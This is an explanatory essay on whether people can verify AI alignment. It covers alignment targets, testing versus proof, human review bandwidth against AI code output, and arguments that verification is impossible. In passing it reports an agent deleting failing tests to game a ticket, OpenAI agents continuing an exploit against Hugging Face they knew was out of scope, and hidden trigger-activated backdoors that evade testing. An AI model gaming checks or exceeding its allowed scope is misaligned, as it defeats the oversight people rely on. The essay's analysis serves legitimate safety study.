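# Can people verify that large automated systems are aligned with human values?

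## What does it mean to verify that a system is aligned?

AI alignment is the match between what an AI system does or pursues and a stated target, such as its users' intentions or human values. Verifying alignment means establishing, to a stated standard of confidence, that the two match. Computer scientists have checked programs against written requirements for decades, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI. Large AI systems are harder to verify because people disagree about what the target should be and because the systems produce more code, text and decisions than anyone can read.

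A company might hand the upkeep of its software to several thousand coding agents. A coding agent is a program built around a large language model. It receives a task in plain English, reads and edits source code, runs commands and submits the result. The model is a neural network, a long calculation whose outcome depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, while an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve the prediction. They then adjust the parameters further using people's ratings of the model's answers, written principles or rewards for completed tasks. Nobody chooses the individual parameters, and they contain no readable statement of what the agent is for.

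Suppose the head of engineering says that the agents are aligned. She might mean that they did the work requested in their tickets last month, or that they would never harm a customer, whatever anyone typed into them. A month of records could come close to verifying the first claim, but it could not verify the second.

### Aligned with what?

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things that an AI system might align with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A single work request can show how they differ. A manager writes, "Make the failing tests pass by Friday." A test here is a short program that checks whether another program works.

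Suppose a manager files a ticket asking a software agent to get rid of failing tests, and the agent deletes them. The agent has arguably followed the instruction, since no failing test remains, and a checker can confirm this from the ticket and the record of changes. But the manager wanted the fault repaired, so the agent did not do what she intended. To detect that failure, the checker has to know what she meant, which she never wrote down.

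People's revealed preferences are the ones their choices show. If the company's engineers habitually approve quick patches without reading them, they reveal a preference for speed. Their informed preferences, which no log records, are what they would want if they reasoned well and had the facts, including how many outages the quick patches had caused.

Interests are what is good for someone, whether or not they want it. An agent serving the company's interests might replace an ageing payment module that nobody had mentioned. Judging that decision requires predicting its effects and having some account of what is good for the company. Finally, values concern what the agent morally ought to do, according to an individual or a society. Suppose the next ticket asks for a web page that makes subscriptions hard to cancel. An agent that builds the page well matches the instruction, the intention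 and the preference behind it, and perhaps the company's financial interest, but many people would still say that it did wrong.

A claim that a system is aligned becomes more useful as the target moves from instructions towards values, but evidence for it becomes harder to get. Meeting one target is also weak evidence that a system meets the others. Researchers have not always distinguished between these targets. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers from a search that ran to November 2023 and found that their definitions of alignment, where they gave one, were "diverse and often shallow". Some treat alignment as the coordination of mathematical objectives and others as a fit between social norms and values, so two teams could both report that their systems are aligned and mean different things.

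### Can anyone pin the target down?

The computer scientist Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that loose wording is only part of the problem. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and after a bad result almost anyone can say that they never intended it. If harm by itself counts as evidence of misalignment, then misalignment can explain every failure, and no test could refute that explanation. Harm is also an unreliable sign, because an aligned system can cause it by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. People therefore have to state what they intend before they know the outcome, much as negligence law judges an act by what the person could have known at the time.

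He gives the example of an AI system that invents the transformer, the network design behind current language models, in 2000. The system looks aligned judged by the intentions and knowledge of that time. If transformers later contribute to some severe harm, the system would count as misaligned decades afterwards under a standard based on outcomes, even though the system had not changed.

If the target is fixed in advance, evaluators can also judge a system misaligned before any harm appears. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and continued anyway. Evaluators could classify that behaviour as misaligned from the limits of the task alone, whatever damage followed.

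Even if the target is fixed early, someone still has to choose it, and he objects that people's values conflict. He cites results in social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual views into a collective decision, which show that no single objective can meet every reasonable demand. The problem arises even in narrow projects. Researchers trying to remove bias from a language system deleted its association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to judge which link was a stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning.

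Verifying alignment also involves finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. People's behaviour is incomplete evidence of their values, and some of the relevant facts may not exist yet. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds. The work is harmless until a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related binding interaction.

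Großmann's most important point for verification is that a system can change the target it is meant to align with, which he calls performative target shift. For example, the company's engineers might at first insist on code that a person can follow. After two years of approving the agents' output, they might no longer mind code that only other agents can follow, and say in a survey that they are satisfied. A checker who takes the target from current preferences would record an improvement, even though only the engineers had changed. Großmann presents such drift mainly as a possibility, with growing public acceptance of AI agency as his example, and does not measure how large it is. A dated copy of the original target would at least let checkers see that it had changed.

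These objections are much stronger when the target is "human values" than when it is a set of instructions. Großmann grants that for narrow tasks people can state a target explicitly, for example by restricting an agent to a list of approved actions.

For the broader targets, the main reply is that people need not agree on values if they can agree on a fair way of choosing principles. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) defends the view, developed with Geoffrey Keeling, that AI should be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces. They argue that an AI system affects people who never gave it instructions and who hold different beliefs about value, so its operators owe those people reasons they could accept. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise favours principles that are reached through fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse, with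 some room for local custom.

Großmann accepts that this is more plausible than a single correct value system, but argues that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. He is right, but the move may be worth making. People who will never agree about the good life still accept court verdicts and election results. A process also produces a dated text that a checker can use. If engineers, lawyers and customer representatives adopt a written policy for the agents on 1 March, a checker can determine whether the agents follow it.

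The text alone is not enough, though. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that agreeing on a procedure helps settle whose aims count but leaves other sources of misalignment in place. A policy requiring agents to treat customers fairly also does not settle whether a cancellation page with four screens is fair. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that such gaps are a basic feature of any alignment built on principles, because general principles never determine their own application. Someone has to interpret them case by case, and a checker needs access to those interpretations as well as to the text. McKinlay and colleagues accordingly define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. Nobody can certify such a process permanently, but people can check a system against the version of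 the target in force on a given day.

### Three questions inside one claim

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Even when a company has one, the statement "we have verified that the agents are aligned" combines separate claims that the specification is right, that the agents meet it, and that they will continue to meet it.

Engineers have separate names for the first two. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "validation" for the question "did I build the right system?" and "verification" for "did I build the system right?" A cleaning robot can meet its specification and still be the wrong system. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) observes that the requirement should concern how clean the floor is, because a robot that maximises dirt collected could tip the dirt out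 and collect it again. Nobody can prove that a specification is desirable, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to prove it against.

The question of persistence arises because systems change. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, distinguishes deciding whether a fixed system has a safety property from deciding in advance whether it will keep that property after modifying itself. The company replaces the underlying model every few months, and its agents may rewrite their own tools, so a verdict reached in March applies only to the system as it was in March.

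### Testing, proof and audit on one small function

The main methods of checking are easiest to compare on a small example. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses a function that returns its input, with the specification that the output must be at least 1 for any input within 0.1 of 1. If inputs have two decimal places, there are 21 in this range, from 0.90 to 1.10.

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and judging what it does. A tester tries inputs of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, sees all three pass, and concludes that the function works. This is inductive confirmation, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. An input of 0.99 gives 0.99, which is too low, so the conclusion is false even though each observation was correct. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the philosopher Karl Popper to recommend treating a safety claim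 as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests. A tester who followed this advice would have started with 0.90, where failure was most likely.

Deductive confirmation starts from a description of the system and stated assumptions, and proves that the specification follows. For the present specification, the attempted proof fails and produces 0.99 as a counterexample. If the requirement is relaxed to "at least 0.9", the proof succeeds, because the function returns its input and the input is at least 0.9. This covers all 21 inputs without running any of them. Formal verification is proof of this kind, for every input in a stated range. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. If someone gives the function 0.5, it returns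 0.5, which violates the relaxed requirement. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the input is at least 0.9 no longer holds.

An audit is a broader investigation that may combine tests with an examination of a system's internals, training data, logs and developer's records. An auditor of the small function would read its one line of code, go through the test records and ask why the tester tried nothing below 1. This requires more than black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs. White-box access also includes the parameters and internal activity. For the coding agents, it would give the auditor billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way they would read a line of code.

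A verifier is sound if it never passes a system that violates its specification, and complete if it passes every system that meets its specification. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that soundness prevents missed violations and completeness prevents false alarms. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a verifier that fails every system is sound. The three-input test was unsound because it passed a function that violated the original specification.

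Real verifiers often give up completeness more subtly, by using approximations that save computation. Suppose an agent rewrites the function as x + x − x, which still returns x. A verifier tracks only the range of each term, without accounting for all three being the same number. It calculates that the output could be as low as 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7, so it rejects the function even though the function meets the relaxed requirement. The verifier is sound, because its calculated range always contains the true output, but it is incomplete.

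Trying all 21 inputs would be both sound and complete, but the number of cases grows quickly for larger functions. A function with ten inputs, each with 21 possible values, has 21 to the tenth power combinations, about 17 trillion, and doubling the number of inputs squares that figure. Exhaustive checking is therefore not tractable, because a tractable verifier's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system, which means roughly that doubling the size multiplies the time by no more than a fixed factor.

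### Certainty and high confidence

The company wants to know whether its agents will ever submit a change that exposes customer data. A claim of certainty would be that no agent will do so on any input, which a single counterexample would disprove. A claim of high confidence would be that, with 95% confidence, fewer than one change in a million will do so, as long as future work resembles the sampled work. This claim could also be wrong, but one counterexample would not be enough to disprove it.

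Several well-known arguments against verification refute only the stronger kind of claim. Gumbau Mezquita's central theorem is that no general procedure can certify highly expressive systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably". The theorem does not cover procedures that tolerate some errors or decline to judge some safe systems. He argues that weaker schemes can also fail, but he proves only that for each scheme, some possible system evades it. He does not show how often real systems would, and he notes that his result does not show that self-modifying systems are actually unsafe. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) includes a similar theorem that for any list of alignment techniques, there is some system whose alignment error none of them reduces to exactly zero, though that error could be one in a trillion.

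*The Alignment Trap* also argues that a system could contain a hidden failure set off only by a trigger generated by a pseudorandom function, a formula whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. Tests on ordinary inputs would almost never cause this failure, so the measured failure rate would be tiny and accurate for those inputs. But an attacker with the key could cause the failure at will. A statement of confidence therefore has to specify which inputs it covers and whether an attacker may choose them. This is why *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* considers the 0.1% of cases that failed more informative than a 99.9% score.

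The acceptable failure rate also depends on scale. If 4,000 agents each submit 50 changes a day, a success rate of 99.9% still means 200 bad changes daily. At one failure in a million, there is a bad change about every five days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a bad change does, since it could be a clumsy comment or a deleted customer database. Großmann agrees that many applications do not need perfect behaviour, but he warns that rare failures accumulate over millions of uses and can spread through copying and interaction. His warning is a reason to demand a much lower failure rate where the damage could be severe or could spread, but it does not rule out that an achievable rate could be low enough.

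## How much of what machines do can people check?

Review capacity is how much material people can examine and understand in a given time. The company's 4,000 coding agents submit 200,000 changes a day. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, reviewing one day's changes takes 50,000 hours. To keep up, the company would need 6,250 reviewers working eight hours a day, which is more than the number of agents.

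The 15 minutes is an assumption, and a more generous estimate might be half that. But halving it would not matter, because measurements and records show that machines now produce information far faster than people can take it in.

### How fast people take things in

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To get the rate, they ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task, and then how many such questions it would take to identify the one the person chose.

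Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, rather than the five or six bits that a keyboard with dozens of keys would allow, so the typist's rate is 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters.

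The result also holds when people take in information without moving their fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record-holder spent about 5.5 seconds studying a cube that could have been in any of roughly 2 to the power of 65 arrangements. He therefore took in about 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second, before making any moves.

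The published rates vary by task, from about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The rate for reading English, the activity closest to reviewing, is 28 to 45 bits per second, or roughly 340 to 540 words a minute using the same conversion as for typing. That rate is for reading ordinary prose, and a reviewer also has to work out whether what she reads is correct.

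The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a brain-computer interface company, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, even with only 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten readings a second. Paradromics gets that figure by treating every combination of positions as equally likely at every moment. Zheng and Meister would first subtract whatever is predictable, as they did with English spelling.

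In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts the estimate and explains why it can be so low when human movement is so intricate. The estimate counts choices that change the outcome of a task. Someone solving a cube chooses only a few turns each second, and the measure adds nothing for the grip, muscle coordination and touch that each turn requires. Jiang leaves open whether a faster stream of plans runs inside the brain without reaching behaviour. The relevant activity in code review is conscious judgement, and Sauerbrei considers the case for a very low rate of conscious judgement "pretty airtight".

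The gap looks most extreme when a person tries to read the model itself. Someone who took in 10 bits per second throughout a 2,000-hour working year would take in 7.2 × 10⁷ bits. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, occupies 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so reading it would take about 220,000 working years. It would take about 49,000 working years at 45 bits per second, the top of the range for reading, and nearly 5,000 at the 465 bits per second that Paradromics calculated for posture.

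These numbers illustrate scale, but they do not measure how hard verification is. Nobody verifies a system by reading its parameters, and a person who had read them all would still not know what the agent will do with tomorrow's ticket. The comparison also mixes two kinds of bit. Sixteen bits is the storage space a parameter takes up, whereas the human rate counts only the information left after removing everything predictable. People can sometimes check a lot by reading very little. For example, the proof about the small function that returns its input covered all 21 inputs and required reading one line of code.

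### How fast machines produce it

GitHub, where developers store much of the world's software, handled about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was handling 275 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The same article reports that at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, human code review has become the constraint on how fast software gets written.

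*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large programming project in which one person supervised many copies of an AI model. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. He used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. He ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and the work took 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The account is his own, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025, so he was also describing his employer's product.

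The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them as they arrived, Sumner would have had to read more than one line a second, day and night, for 11 days. If a careful reviewer can follow 300 lines an hour, reading the whole change would take about 20 months of full-time work. At its peak, Claude was writing about 1,300 lines a minute, and at that reviewer's pace each minute of writing would have required more than four hours of reading.

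Sumner read a lot of the code side by side with the original, but he could not have read it all at that pace. He relied on Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks, and on other copies of Claude he had told to find faults in every change. He spent much of his own effort checking whether those reviewers were catching real discrepancies. When he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

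The new version introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work stopped working, and the team has since fixed them all. That is impressive for a change of this size, though the count excludes any regressions nobody has noticed. The project also had an advantage that most alignment questions lack, because the old program already showed what the new one should do and automated tests could check much of that behaviour.

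### Speed, volume and density

People can fail to check a machine's work for different reasons, and the Bun project ran into three of them.

One obstacle is speed, because some actions finish before anyone can review them. About two minutes after Sumner set Claude to work on all 1,448 Zig files, the copies of Claude began to interfere with one another. One copy ran a command that sets unfinished work aside, another ran the command that restores it, and a third ran a command that discards it. Sumner banned those commands and restarted the work. He lost little, because the files were easy to produce again. If an agent had spent those two minutes sending payments or deleting customer records, correcting its instructions afterwards would not have undone the damage.

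An operator can deal with speed by making the agents wait for approval, but the requests then pile up because there are too many for people to read. A supervisor who divided an eight-hour day equally among 4,000 agents could give each about seven seconds. With 30,000 agents, each would get less than one second.

Information density, the amount of information relevant to alignment in each unit of a system's activity or description, is a different problem. When it is high, judging a few lines can take expertise and context, so even a reviewer with plenty of time can fail. Most of the regressions in Bun came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. In one case, the original Zig code added a file to an internal list inside an "assert", a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig always carried out that step, but the equivalent Rust statement runs only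 in the versions that developers use for testing. The public version therefore skipped the step, which sometimes broke a feature that updates web pages during development. The two passages matched line by line, so to find the fault, a reviewer had to know this rule about Rust and notice that the check also added a file to the list.

Another regression occurred because Claude had written 64 as a placeholder where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects had.

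Checking is similarly difficult when the goal is broader than working code. The web page that makes subscriptions hard to cancel might take a minute to read, but judging whether it is fair requires knowledge of the customers, the law and the company's own policy, none of which is in the code. Hiring more people helps with volume, but it helps with density only if they have the knowledge the item requires.

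### What happens when reviewers fall behind

The most detailed evidence on how reviewers cope comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that a developer submits for review, and merging it makes it part of the main code.

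The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs showing when each developer used AI tools. Early adopters were already much more productive before they adopted AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption instead of comparing users with non-users. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

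The average active developer's output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to the AI tools, but they are less sure of its size than of its direction because developers chose for themselves when to adopt the tools. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

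At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers commented on about 21% of all pull requests, down from about 39%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Even so, the company's usual measures of code problems changed little. Developers still merged most pull requests, though the rate fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo merged changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because if the agents had added a lot of obviously broken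 code, developers would have had to remove it.

The flat revert rate doesn't show that the unread code was sound. The merge rate is especially weak evidence, because merging depends on review, which had become more lenient. Reverts can miss security holes, slow damage to the structure of the code and faults that take longer than a few weeks to appear. Even at a flat rate, the number of reverts rises as the total grows, and the estimated number per developer rose by about 40%. The company may also have labelled mainly safer changes as AI-written, which would make AI-written code look better than it should in comparison with other code.

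A more basic problem with the revert rate is that developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault. If fewer people read the code, some faults will go unnoticed for longer, which can keep the revert rate low. A low revert rate is also very weak evidence of alignment with anything beyond working software. A hard-to-cancel subscription page, for example, works exactly as its designer intended, so no crash would lead developers to revert it.

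This was one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and set no limits on what developers could spend on them. Evidence from elsewhere is mostly similar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and that rate held steady throughout. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may have depended more on who submitted the code than on the use of AI.

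The review rate was much lower for a group that the study calls fleet operators, falling below 30%. This overstates the drop, because the set of repositories also changed. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to about 40%. Fleet operators already received less review than other contributors before that decline.

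The evidence from open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Developers with little stake in a project got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined received more comments on average than human ones. They still merged faster, perhaps because the agents were doing smaller, better-defined tasks. Comments are an imperfect measure of human attention, since review bots wrote about half of them at the company with the doubling target.

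An approval without comments is hard to interpret. The reviewer may have read the change carefully and had nothing to add, or may have approved it only because an AI reviewer already had. The second case is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. This bias can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. He and colleagues cite earlier research warning that people drift into this over-reliance when they cannot keep up with what they supervise.

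Their own data cannot show how often it happened, because nobody knows which of the approved changes were faulty. The company could find out by planting known faults in a sample of changes, showing some reviewers a machine's approval and others no verdict, and counting how many faults each group missed. Without a test like that, a 68% review rate shows only how often someone looked at a change, not how often they would have caught a problem.

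### Why more reviewers would not be enough

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute identify five bottlenecks in how people supervise AI. People's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, and they have limited attention and capacity for work. They are also limited in their counterfactual reasoning, and they can verify only what their expertise equips them to judge.

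All five could affect the company's reviewers. A reviewer might approve a change on Friday afternoon that she would have questioned on Monday morning. Two reviewers might read the cancellation page equally carefully and disagree about whether it is acceptable. The 200,000 daily changes exhaust their attention. Reviewers need counterfactual reasoning, or working out what would have happened if things had been different, to judge whether an agent that handled one customer's request properly would have done so if the customer had tried to trick it. The vanished step in Bun shows how much can depend on expertise.

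These weaknesses matter both before and after deployment. Voudouris and colleagues point out that developers use human judgements to select training data and teach models what people prefer, and later to audit the models and oversee their work. If raters reward code that only looks correct, they may train the model to produce more of it, and reviewers who miss the same errors will approve it.

The researchers propose using the cognitive and social sciences to make human judgements more reliable and to extend them to tasks that people could not assess unaided. Some of the bottlenecks look easier to relieve than others. A company can get more attention by hiring reviewers, and more expertise by training them or bringing in specialists. But if its reviewers disagree about what it owes a customer who wants to leave, hiring many more will mostly give it a more precise measure of their disagreement.

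## Do human limits by themselves make verification impossible?

The gap between what machines produce and what people can read is the starting point for an argument that nobody can ever confirm that a large system is aligned. Its steps are these:

1. The system does more than people can examine.
2. Anything they leave unexamined could matter to whether the system is aligned.
3. People can shorten the material with summaries, samples or tools, but then they have to trust whatever did the shortening.
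4. So people cannot confirm that the system is aligned.

The coding agents make 200,000 changes a day, so people cannot examine everything. Anything unexamined could matter, but that alone proves little, since any flaw in a bridge's steel could matter too and engineers still certify bridges. The conclusion depends on the premise about summaries. If people could trust a summary only after reading everything it covered, summaries would save no work and the conclusion would follow. It would not follow if people could establish with less work that a summary is trustworthy.

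If an AI reviewer reports that none of today's changes touched the payment module, an engineer can verify this without reading the changes. She can write a ten-line program that lists every altered file and checks whether any are in the payment folder. She still has to trust the software that recorded the changes, but she can read the whole program herself, so she doesn't have to rely on an AI reviewer whose workings nobody can read.

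A report that none of the changes weakened security is harder to check. She could review 300 randomly chosen changes for 15 minutes each, which would take 75 hours rather than the 50,000 needed to review them all. If she found no security fault, she could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the day's changes contained a fault she would recognise. A sample of 300 would give the same assurance for two million changes. But 1% of 200,000 is 2,000 changes, and a single one could expose the customer database. Sampling can therefore justify trusting a summary when the concern is common faults, but it is much weaker evidence that there is no rare, serious fault.

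### Wiener's two time scales

Wiener (1960) made an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and therefore stays under their control. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that it might act before they understood it, making their criticism "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

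Wiener cited draughts programs that learned from records of past games and could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He also imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time in those six months, but he didn't know that he needed to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles may be unable to stand because he gets no information about the position of his limbs.

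All of this concerns intervening while a machine is running. It does not rule out checking the machine beforehand, and Wiener concluded that people should check beforehand. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt, he wrote, its users "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

Wiener also saw why that would be difficult. A machine for fighting a nuclear war could not learn from real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. He thought designers would also lack an effective understanding of many of the steps by which learning machines reached their conclusions. People who cannot react in time therefore have to check the machine early, or limit it to actions they can undo later.

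### What Ashby's law requires

Four years before Wiener's article, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which he called the law of requisite variety. Roughly, to hold something steady, a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses.

Suppose a dial has nine positions, numbered 0 to 8, and wraps round from 8 to 0. Something knocks it to an arbitrary position, and a regulator who can see the dial tries to return it to 0, but she can turn it forward by only 0, 3 or 6 places. She can reach 0 from position 3 by turning it 6 places, but from position 4 she can reach only 4, 7 or 1. Whatever strategy she follows, the nine possible knocks will leave the dial in at least three different final positions, because nine disturbances divided by three responses is three.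 She would need nine different turns to return it to 0 every time.

A supervisor with a handful of controls may still be able to manage 4,000 agents, because the law applies only when the same response leads to different results after different disturbances, as it does when the regulator turns the dial by a fixed amount. If she also has a reset button that sets the dial to 0 from any position, that one response corrects all nine knocks. Shutting an agent down and restoring yesterday's copy of the code works in much the same way. The supervisor doesn't need to know which of a thousand possible mistakes the agent made, as long as the mistake affected only the code.

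A verifier has less to do than a regulator. If she only has to report whether the dial reads 0, she needs just two answers, yes and no. She has to tell 0 from the other eight positions, but she doesn't have to tell those eight apart or correct any of them. So Ashby's law gives no reason to think that a verifier must match the variety of the system she is checking. Her difficulties are deciding which states are acceptable and getting evidence that distinguishes them from the rest.

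### Machinery that maintains itself

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has developed Landry's reasoning in essays and forum discussions, make a more drastic case. It concerns self-sufficient learning machinery, meaning AI together with all the mines, factories and robots it would need to replace its own parts and make more of them. No such machinery exists, but Landry and Ellen expect companies to end up with it if they keep automating.

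Ellen argues that nobody could keep this machinery safe by inspecting its internals, because the danger lies in how those internals affect their surroundings. He lists 14 reasons. One, which resembles Ashby's law, is that monitoring the local effects of a single unit of code takes more code than the unit contains. Others are that correction always comes after a delay, and that a change too small for any sensor to register can grow into a large one. He also warns that when developers remove the faults they can detect, they select for the faults they can't. He compares a part of a neural network to the liver. A schoolchild learns that the liver filters toxins, a biology student learns several more functions, and a specialist eventually realises that she will never list everything it does in every patient.

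Landry and Ellen then predict that parts whose side effects help produce more such parts will become more common, whether or not anyone intended it. Computer hardware and human bodies also need different conditions. Making chips, for example, requires extreme heat, while people need to stay near room temperature. They argue that a control system can correct only the effects it can sense and model, whereas this selection acts on all of them. They conclude that the machinery would gradually change the Earth toward the conditions it needs until people could no longer live there, even if its builders had given it benign goals.

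In online discussions, critics have tended to accept that this pressure exists but deny that it must prevail. They point out that societies can refuse a tempting option for many generations, as most Hindus in India refuse to eat cows, and that a civilisation of machines might keep a similar rule about leaving the Earth alone. Defenders reply that people and cows need almost the same environment, that a few thousand years is short by evolutionary standards, and that nearly every part of the machine population would have to keep the rule. Another suggestion is to add so many independent safeguards that all of them would have to fail together before protection was lost. Defenders accept that this works for aircraft software, where conditions are stable and engineers know what they are protecting, but argue that machinery which keeps learning would change in ways its original safeguards could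 not contain.

The critics are right that Landry and Ellen have not proved their central step, that incomplete control must fail. All control is incomplete, but it can still work. A thermostat measures only the temperature of the air in a room, and that is enough to keep the room at 20 degrees. To prove impossibility, Landry and Ellen would have to show that the lethal effects must be among those that no one can detect and correct in time. Defenders of the argument often answer that whoever wants to build the machinery should bear the burden of proof. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to build it, but it is not evidence that safety is impossible.

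They also make a weaker claim, that nobody could establish that the risk of extinction stays below some acceptable figure. This seems much more plausible for machinery that rebuilds itself for centuries, and it would be enough to make verification impossible. But the claim depends little on human slowness, since delays and sensor limits would also hamper a machine monitor. It also has little bearing on this year's coding agents, which run on computers that people buy, install and can unplug.

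### The cost of agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, replaces such general arguments with theorems. He models alignment as reaching agreement and calculates how much the parties must communicate to do so.

His model has N participants, some of them people and some AI systems, and M objectives. Each objective scores every possible situation from 0 to 1. For the coding agents, one objective might score how secure a change is and another how easy it is to maintain. The participants begin with different beliefs and different private information about their situation. They exchange messages and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. They agree when, for every objective, the scores that any two of them expect differ by no more than ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. If ε is 0.05 and the manager expects a security score of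 0.80, the agent's expectation has to lie between 0.75 and 0.85.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case the participants must exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

The proof uses a hard case in which every participant holds a private number and all must agree on the sum. Nobody can estimate the sum well without learning about the other numbers, and a tighter tolerance requires learning them more precisely. The proof also appears in an earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025).

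The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it is useful only for comparing cases. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it. Requiring stricter agreement raises it less, since cutting ε tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, only doubles the minimum. Faster computers would not lower it, because the participants in this model already reason perfectly and without delay.

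The work required only doubles when the number of objectives, M, doubles, so Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable depends on M being enormous. M would be about a billion if people's values required a separate objective for every situation that thirty yes-or-no facts can distinguish. But a single objective, such as a rule against exposing customer data, can cover a vast number of situations. How far the rest of human values can be compressed in this way is an open question that the theorem does not settle.

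Nayebi gets a harsher result for a narrower class of exchanges. Here each bit of a message can shift the probabilities by only a limited factor, and participants who begin with different beliefs first have to construct a shared starting point. The minimum cost then becomes proportional to

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)),

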